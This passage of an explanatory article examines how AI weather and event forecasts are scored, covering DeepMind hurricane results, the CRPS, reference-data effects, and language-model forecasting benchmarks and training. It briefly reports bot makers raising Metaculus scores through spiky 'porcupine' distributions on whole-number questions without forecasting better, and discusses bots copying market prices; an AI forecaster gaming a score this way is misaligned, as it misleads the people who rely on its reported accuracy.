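| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the error of DeepMind's model was 16% lower than NHC's at 48 hours and 18% lower at 72. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" NHC from 12 to 72 hours, which seems too modest. The five-day figures are less certain because they include only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm. The model also wasn't available for the season's first two Atlantic storms or first five Pacific ones.

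DeepMind had no such advantage in forecasting wind strength. It was about as accurate as NHC in the Atlantic, and NHC's official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The comparison also doesn't fully separate human forecasting from AI, because NHC's forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the season.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". This is true of Atlantic track forecasts over 2023–25 when compared with the models that have a three-year record, but DeepMind's 2025 track forecasts were an exception.

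Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, gives as its headline result that the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as previous models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because the model made those forecasts before the storms happened, so nobody could have tuned it to them, even by accident.

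The 2026 figures are preliminary. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports James Franklin's analysis of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, found that DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than NHC's at five days, and that its wind forecasts were about as good. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported in mid-October that DeepMind was still ahead in track forecasting. NHC published its 2025 verification on 30 March 2026, so the final figures for 2026 will probably appear next spring.

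Most of the 2026 evidence will probably come from the Pacific. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), by NOAA, which runs NHC, lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, only one of them a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to NOAA figures quoted in Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over as El Niño Stifles* (2026).

Average track error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, which matters to emergency managers because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. Local 10 notes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest track error, but its forecasts jumped around much more. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

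### Scoring a range of possibilities

Many weather models now produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts showing the range of what might happen. DeepMind generated 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Meteorologists often score the whole ensemble with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), where lower is better. It extends the Brier score from yes/no events to quantities such as temperature.

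Suppose the noon temperature in Leeds will be 14°C if a cold front arrives by then and 22°C if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. A large ensemble that represents this correctly has half its forecasts at 14°C and half at 22°C. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for forecasting whether the temperature will be at or below each possible threshold. For any threshold between 14°C and 22°C, the forecast probability is 50%, so the penalty is 0.25 whichever temperature occurs. Outside that range, the forecast probability is 0% or 100% and always correct, so there is no penalty. The CRPS over the eight degrees is therefore 8 × 0.25 = 2.

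Another formula gives the same result:

CRPS = average distance from forecast to outcome − ½ × average distance between two forecasts

Here, the forecasts are on average 4 degrees from the outcome. Two forecasts picked at random also differ by 4 degrees on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that, giving 4 − 2 = 2. The second term lowers the CRPS when the forecasts are spread out, but exaggerating the spread makes the score worse because it increases the first term by more. For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

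Forecasters can use a similar score, called the energy score, for positions on a map. Lowry says the company HurriLab used it for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. DeepMind's ensembles did best, followed by two other AI ensembles, with the two traditional physics-based ones well behind. This was only one storm, so the result adds little to the seasonal averages.

### Scores that reward blur

A forecaster may know that the noon temperature in Leeds will be one of two values that average 18°C. If the forecaster must give a single temperature and is scored by squared error, 18°C gets the best expected score, even though the temperature will certainly not be 18°C.

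| Forecast for noon | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14°C | 32 | 4 |
| 18°C | 16 | 4 |
| Half the ensemble at 14°C, half at 22°C | 16, using the ensemble's average | 2 |

The ensemble's average has the same squared error as the single forecast of 18°C, although the ensemble contains much more information. The CRPS does reward that information.

A weather model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes at each point on the map. Further ahead, the possibilities spread out and their average becomes smoother, with weaker storms and lower peaks. Scoring each point separately makes this worse because of what meteorologists call the *double penalty*. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, explain that a model that predicts a realistic storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized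 both where it put the storm and where the storm actually was. A model that predicts no storm is penalized only once.

A model can predict far fewer extremes when it forecasts further ahead. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) counted how often models predicted winds above the local record for the month, over land in 2020. FuXi, an AI model that gives a single forecast, predicted such winds 1,096 times two days ahead but only 38 times ten days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based model predicted them about 4,400 times at two days and 4,700 at ten. Blurring probably explains FuXi's drop, though the AI model Pangu-Weather didn't show the same drop.

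Biegert and colleagues argue that comparing models by squared error may be unfair, because AI developers often train their models to minimize it, whereas physics-based models solve equations of motion and aren't trained on any score. Several newer AI ensembles, including DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, are trained on the CRPS instead, which rewards a realistic spread of possibilities. But the ordinary CRPS still treats each place separately, so an ensemble can score well even if the winds and rain in a single forecast don't fit together into a plausible storm.

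### The truth is an estimate too

No instrument measures the temperature at every point on Earth, so weather centres combine millions of observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a recent short-range forecast, which fills the gaps. The result, called an *analysis*, is their best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A *reanalysis* is a series of these estimates covering decades of past weather, all made with one fixed system so that 1985 and 2020 are comparable. The best known is the European Centre's ERA5. Many AI weather models are trained on it, and researchers often use it to score them.

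Smoothing the reference map used to score forecasts can make every forecast look better. Suppose the true humidity at neighbouring points alternates between 4 and 8 units. A blurred forecast of 6 everywhere is wrong by 2 units at each point. If the evaluator has also smoothed the reference map to 6, the same forecast appears perfect.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *HealDA*, named after the AI system they built to produce an analysis directly from observations. They scored the same forecasts from three forecasting systems against both ERA5 and HealDA's smoother analysis. Every system's humidity forecasts scored as well against HealDA's analysis as forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later did against ERA5. Gupta and colleagues equate a real 24-hour gain with about a decade of traditional model development.

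The effect depends on the variable. For a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, switching to HealDA's analysis left scores almost unchanged or slightly worse. The effect is a problem mainly when each system is scored against its own analysis, which is standard practice for physics-based models. A developer whose AI system produces smooth analyses can then get better scores without forecasting any better. The CRPS is proper only if all the systems are scored against the same reference.

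Even when all forecasts are scored against the same reference, the choice of reference can change which one scores better. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. All four had better CRPS values than the European ensemble when ERA5 was the reference. When the reference was instead the starting fields of the European Centre's high-resolution forecasts, three of the AI ensembles had CRPS values 43% to 61% worse than the European ensemble's at 48 hours. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, was still 31% better.

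They found the same reversal among models that give a single forecast. The table shows these models' typical temperature errors (the square root of the average squared error) at 48 hours over land in 2020.

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the European Centre's starting fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Centre, physics-based | 1.60°C | 0.96°C |
| GraphCast, AI | 0.98°C | 1.36°C |
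| Pangu-Weather, AI | 1.08°C | 1.33°C |
| FuXi, AI | 1.02°C | 1.41°C |

The likely reason is that each model does best against the data most closely related to it. Most of the AI models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, while the European Centre's forecasts come from the same system as the second reference. WeatherNext 2, which kept its lead, was also trained on ERA5, but its developers then fine-tuned it on the European Centre's fields and started its forecasts from them. The study didn't test this explanation separately, and it can't show which reference is closer to the real atmosphere.

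The two references differ even on which records were broken in 2020. ERA5 has 7,754 cases of record heat over land, and only a third of them are also records in the European Centre's fields. For record winds, ERA5 has 2,676 cases and the European Centre's fields have 5,096.

Rankings don't always reverse. Biegert and colleagues got broadly similar results when they scored forecasts against ERA5 and against the European Centre's analysis. They had first recalibrated every model's forecasts, and for the comparison with the European Centre's analysis they used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the Centre's data. The reversals may therefore come partly from constant offsets and mismatched starting points, which matter less when measuring how much useful information a forecast contains.

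Weather stations provide a more independent check. Loveday and Hertneky used them to evaluate rain forecasts because ERA5 is too dry over the United States. An AI model trained on ERA5 may learn to be too dry as well, and an evaluator who also uses ERA5 may not notice the error. But stations don't cover the whole globe, and a narrow storm can miss a gauge, so its reading may not represent the surrounding area.

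These problems affect the hurricane results less, because NHC scores every model against the same best track. DeepMind trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it may have learned to match the way analysts smooth a track. That could lower its measured error by a few miles, but it probably doesn't explain a lead of 15 nautical miles at three days.

### The forecaster's dilemma

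After a disaster, people ask who saw it coming. But if evaluators score forecasters only on the disasters that happened, they reward whoever predicts disaster most often. *Forecaster's dilemma*, a 2017 paper by Lerch and colleagues, describes the choice forecasters then face between giving an honest forecast and giving one that will look good afterwards.

Suppose 100 summer mornings look identical on the weather charts. The temperature reaches 38°C on ten of the days and 30°C on the other ninety, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hotter. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of 38°C every morning, while an alarmist predicts 38°C with certainty. The table shows their average CRPS.

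| Forecaster | Ten hot days only | All 100 days | All 100 days, thresholds above 35°C only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 6.48 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 7.20 | 2.70 |

On the hot days alone, the alarmist looks perfect. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster's score is ten times better.

The last column uses a *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which adds up the Brier penalties only for the temperatures that matter, here those above 35°C. It still includes every day, so the alarmist is penalized for ninety false alarms. The score remains proper because the evaluator chooses the threshold before seeing which days turned out hot. Loveday and Hertneky describe earlier research in which meteorologists and automated temperature forecasts had similar ordinary squared errors, but the meteorologists did better at extremes when the squared error was threshold-weighted.

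Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a sound forecast look biased. If the honest forecaster has to give a single number and reports the average, 30.8°C, that number will be 7.2 degrees too low on every hot day. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models underestimated record-breaking weather, and that their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. They concluded that the models struggle to go beyond what they have seen in training. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern, because the more extreme the selected outcomes are, the further they lie from the forecast. Growing underestimates are therefore not enough to show that the models can't handle unprecedented weather, though this doesn't prove that they can.

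Their own test used threshold-weighted scores, with the threshold at or beyond the local record. With ERA5 as the truth, all four AI ensembles beat the European ensemble on record heat and record cold at 48 hours. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score for heat was 21% better than the European ensemble's, but about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record fell. It was mostly better at not predicting record heat that never came, which is useful to anyone who has to act on warnings. On the records that did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the European ensemble's.

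Some of that advantage may also come from using ERA5 to define the records. The European ensemble has a slightly different climate from ERA5, so it may exceed ERA5's records too easily. For heat that beat the old record by at least two standard deviations of the yearly extremes, the ensemble's probabilities added up to more than eight times as many cases as were observed. ERA5 had only 28 such cases, each a single grid point at a single time, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

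The evidence on extreme cold is stronger. There were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, and all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the European ensemble on the records that were broken. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38°C on those cases, compared with 0.74°C for the European ensemble.

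## What have resolved events shown about language models as forecasters?

Language models now forecast one-off events, such as whether a company will apply to list its shares by March. Evaluators have far fewer outcomes for scoring these forecasts than the millions a year available for weather forecasts. The best AI systems so far look about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. It is harder to tell how much of that accuracy is their own, because some of them have access to prices on prediction markets, where people bet on the same events.

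### Asking before the answer exists

A live benchmark uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorized the answers or found them online. The organizer publishes each question with its resolution rule, stops accepting forecasts at a fixed time, and calculates the scores once the outcomes are known.

Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval for *bots*, programs that typically search for news, prompt one or more language models and submit a forecast automatically. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* covers the January to April 2026 season, in which 173 bots took part. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. One was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, so about one in eleven never produced a score, even with written resolution rules.

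Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site, and they answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days, so both groups had nearly the same news. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, because choosing the ten that did best on these 99 would have rewarded luck.

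For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22 if it happens and 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47 if it doesn't. A score of zero means both teams did equally well.

Some bot makers found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. Metaculus had set up a few questions about whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, in a format that allowed decimal answers. These bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, in a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". People who draw their forecasts on a screen can't easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a whole-number format when it finds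 them.

### How a backtest can leak the answer

A live tournament takes months, and nobody can rerun it with a newer model. A *backtest* is quicker. Researchers ask the model about past events that happened after its training data ended. The model shouldn't know the outcomes, but they can leak to it in several ways.

Developers don't always disclose when a model's training data ends. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found no official cutoff date for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and the models gave inconsistent answers when asked. The researchers therefore tested them only on events after April 2025, when Alibaba released the models.

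Search can also leak the outcome. Even if a search engine filters articles by date, a newspaper may have updated an old article since publishing it, and the ranking of results may reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues instead used a fixed archive of news and showed the models only articles from at least a month before each question resolved.

A forecasting question can contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions they selected included the answer, although they had instructed the model to avoid this. When they trained a small model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaked answers, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. The same kind of training improved its forecasting once they removed the leaks.

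Leaks are one reason to doubt some early claims of superhuman forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model got a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The researchers had applied a statistical correction to the model's probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The model's search tool may also have returned articles from after the cutoff, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

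### Professionals against bots

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The table shows the same comparison for earlier seasons.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
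| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, estimated from the p-value |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%.

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This is no evidence that the professionals were better, but it doesn't show that the teams were equal either. The estimated interval is wider than the spring interval, and it includes a lead of about six points for either side. However, the rise of nearly 20 points since mid-2025 is far too large to attribute to luck.

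Metaculus reports that the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting wins alone would have put the professionals clearly ahead while ignoring how wrong each side was, which a proper score takes into account.

Only a selected team of bots reached parity with the professionals. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots, they scored −12.08 against the professionals. Individual professionals also did better than the team result might suggest. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in summer, though nine had done so in spring.

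The software around the model matters too. In spring, Metaculus entered 65 simple bots of its own, all with the same prompt but mostly with different models, and the best came 18th. In earlier seasons, one of these bots usually finished in the top ten. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) named the Cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best humans. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval's team comparison, because the winner of a contest with many entrants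 is usually lucky as well as good. De Neufville, who considers AI forecasters close to top human performance, works with Preseen, a company whose system came third in the spring cup.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live benchmark, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who forecast exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. Half of the 500 questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions* from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

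In October 2025 the superforecasters still led. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems had likely matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it.

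Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like forecasting, because dataset questions favour a system that can look up a lot of data quickly.

New systems must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, because rankings based on few resolved questions are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, ranks them after about ten days. In July, 17 of its entries ranked above the superforecasters, and the institute expected many of them to stay ahead on dataset questions.

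The institute's main caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024. People and new models have therefore answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving models with people's performance at a single point in time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment added that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

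These are reasonable objections to a precise ranking. But professionals and bots also finished close to a tie in the summer FutureEval comparison, where the professionals worked together on the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that its professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

A new superforecaster round could settle part of this dispute. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander still cited the July post as the evidence from ForecastBench.

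### How much of the score comes from the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price, which works as a probability, so a system can get a good score by copying it. Suppose the price is 90% on each of ten questions and nine of the events happen. A system that copies the price gets an average Brier score of 0.09. ForecastBench converts this to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 70 in this case. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

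In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous author Dominus used the benchmark's scoring rule and 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate the score that copying would get on the real questions. The table shows index scores on market questions as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
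| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than someone who always says 50% when they weren't given the price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but copying it unchanged would have been more accurate still. These models lacked the tools that other entrants can use, so the experiment doesn't show how well a system with good search would do without a price.

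Dominus then tested 527 entries separately against the market. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus says the 442 did worse than the price they "were handed", which is a slight overstatement. Forecasters saw a price from ten days before the due date, but the test appears to use the price on the due date, which is more accurate because traders have had ten more days of news. A simple comparison with the older price still gives a similar result. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying that price.

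Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each beat it in a test without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so its result may still be partly luck.

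A model's forecasts can be close to market prices without being copied from them. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which looks like copying. But half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so an independent forecaster would often give nearly the same number. Dominus acknowledges this limit and adds that outside entrants don't publish what their systems saw. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

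Dominus lists other limits too. The copier's score assumes a typical mix of questions, and the experiment with and without prices covers only the institute's own models. The analysis also leaves out dataset questions, which make up half of the benchmark.

Comparing the published index across dates can be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which newer questions had raised.

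The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market in a backtest on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did about as well as the market, and it explained one forecast by saying it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market put the probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that such certainty is wise. Under the logarithmic score, moving from 92% to 100% improves the score for a correct forecast by only 0.08 points and makes the penalty for a wrong one infinite.

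Whether copying matters depends on what the forecasts are for. A system helps someone who can already see a market price only if it improves on that price, and so far there is little evidence that any system does. If no market covers a question, the user needs to know how well the system forecasts without a price, and scores on market questions may overstate that. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, which prevents one kind of copying, but a bot could still look up a public market on a similar question.

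### Training a model on what happened next

Outcomes can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but waiting months for each one would make training very slow. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by using events that have already resolved and hiding the later evidence from the model.

The researchers choose a cutoff date and generate a yes/no question using only news from before it. The model in training, called the *predictor*, reads only earlier news and gives a probability. A separate model, the *resolver*, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecast, so a well-written argument can't influence its decision. The researchers discard questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence and reward the predictor with the logarithmic score. The resolver can still make mistakes, but it determines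 a fact from new evidence, whereas an LLM judge usually makes a subjective assessment from the same evidence the model had.

The predictor makes four attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Training then favours the 80% forecast most, even if the true chance was only 30%. On most similar questions the event wouldn't happen, and training would favour the low forecasts. Over thousands of questions, the effect of luck mostly averages out.

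The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 500 later questions from the same process and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
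| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training reduced the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and 19% on the generated ones. The trained model also beat an untrained one with about seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts barely helped, so training did more than remove random variation. The untrained model was a weak baseline, though, since forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

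Some of the answers may also have leaked into the model's original training data. *Future-as-Label* says that all the training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Alibaba hasn't published one. The test forecasts start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release. The untrained model's poor score suggests that it remembered few of the answers, so leakage probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

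### Five proper rewards, five different forecasters

Every strictly proper score rewards the same honest report, but the choice of score could still affect how a model learns to forecast. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five of these scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They used each one to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the same 7,076 training questions, 965 test questions and set-up.

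The five rewards were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two *beta* scores, which give extra weight to errors in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average output length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
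| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the model. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's score was only 9% better than that, and the score of the model trained with the Brier reward was 19% better.

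Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179. That gain was more than a third as large as the gain from training with the Brier reward, measured on single forecasts.

The Brier reward gave the best Brier score by only 0.0005, which is too small to matter. When the researchers trained three more models with each of the two leading rewards, the logarithmic reward gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also still gave better calibration, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066. But one of its three runs had an error of 0.063, about as high as with the Brier reward, so a single run may not show this advantage.

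The logarithmic and Brier rewards have the same ideal answer, but they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose a model makes several attempts at forecasting an event that then happens. An attempt of 10% scores 2.30 higher than an attempt of 1% under the logarithmic reward, but only 0.17 higher under the Brier reward. An attempt of 60% scores higher than one of 50% by 0.18 under the logarithmic reward and 0.09 under the Brier reward. The difference between 1% and 10% is therefore nearly 13 times as large as the difference between 50% and 60% under the logarithmic reward, but only about twice as large under the Brier reward. Training with the logarithmic reward thus puts much more pressure on the model to avoid overconfident forecasts than training with the Brier reward does.

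With unlimited data and a perfect training method, these differences shouldn't matter, because every reward would lead to the same honest probabilities. This training stopped well short of that ideal, after 200 steps of 32 questions each, which is less than one pass through the data. The weak result for Beta(8,8) fits this explanation, because that reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 10%, and most events in the data were fairly unlikely.

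The researchers also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, less random noise and better use of information. The Brier reward produced forecasts with more useful information but also more random noise than the logarithmic reward did. This difference persisted in the repeated runs. Users who can average several forecasts may therefore prefer the Brier reward, while those who act on a single forecast may prefer the logarithmic one.

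These results come from only one model and one set of questions. The researchers didn't tune the training separately for each reward, and the trained versions wrote very different amounts, so they didn't get equal computing power.

Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in these results. Everyone behind *Future-as-Label* and three of the five people behind the comparison of rewards work at Lightning Rod Labs, which promotes its own forecasting model in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. The company released the data and trained model from *Future-as-Label*, so other researchers can check that result.

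### Questions without a fixed list of answers

Chandak and colleagues trained models on open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025. A yes/no question includes a possible outcome, but here the model must think of the possible answers itself. It gives one answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The researchers generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,000.

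They first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, under which a model that reports its true confidence scores *p*² on average when its best guess has a probability *p* of being right. On a hard question with *p* = 0.1, that is 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores 0. The model had little to gain from guessing, and about 40% of the time it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

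Chandak and colleagues then added an extra point for a correct answer. This raised the expected reward to *p* + *p*², or 0.11 in this example, so a good guess was worth 11 times as much as before. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating its true confidence still earned the model the highest expected reward. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved while the Brier score got no worse.

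They used this reward to train OpenForecaster8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus to the training data. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B. Some other large models were still more accurate. OpenForecaster8B's calibration also improved on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that did not involve forecasting.

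The answer to each of these questions is a few words long, and another model can compare it with what happened. Chandak and colleagues left out longer forecasts, such as accounts of how a crisis might develop, because it is unclear how to grade them.

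## When does waiting for an outcome fail to give a fair score?

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about events that resolve within months and aren't affected by the forecasts. People who need advice may instead want to know which of two policies would work better, or what the world will be like in 2040. In these cases, scoring a forecast against the eventual outcome can reward a false forecast or take too long to be useful.

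### The option nobody tried

Suppose a city asks a forecaster how likely policies A and B are to succeed. It will adopt the policy with the higher forecast, wait for the result, and score only that forecast, using a Brier penalty. The forecaster believes A has a 60% chance of success and B has 10%.

If they say so, the city adopts A, and their expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If they claim that A has a 5% chance, the city adopts B, and their honest forecast for B has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Their expected penalty is lower when they steer the city towards a policy that will probably fail, because its failure is easy to predict. Since the city never adopts A, their false forecast for A is never checked against a result.

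Paying people only for improving on an earlier forecast can still reward dishonest forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second. An expert agrees about the second but thinks the first has a 70% chance. If the manager hires the second, the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve that forecast. But they can earn something by raising the first developer's forecast to 70% and pushing the second's below that, so that the manager hires the developer they believe is worse.

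The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show. Suppose the city adopts the policy with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

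If the forecaster claims that A has a 5% chance, the city will adopt A only 10% of the time, but A's penalty is now divided by 0.1. Given the forecaster's real belief, the expected Brier penalty for that report is 0.54, so the total rises to about 0.63. The chances of adoption always cancel in expectation, leaving the sum of two ordinary Brier penalties whichever policy the city favours, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the city's choice.

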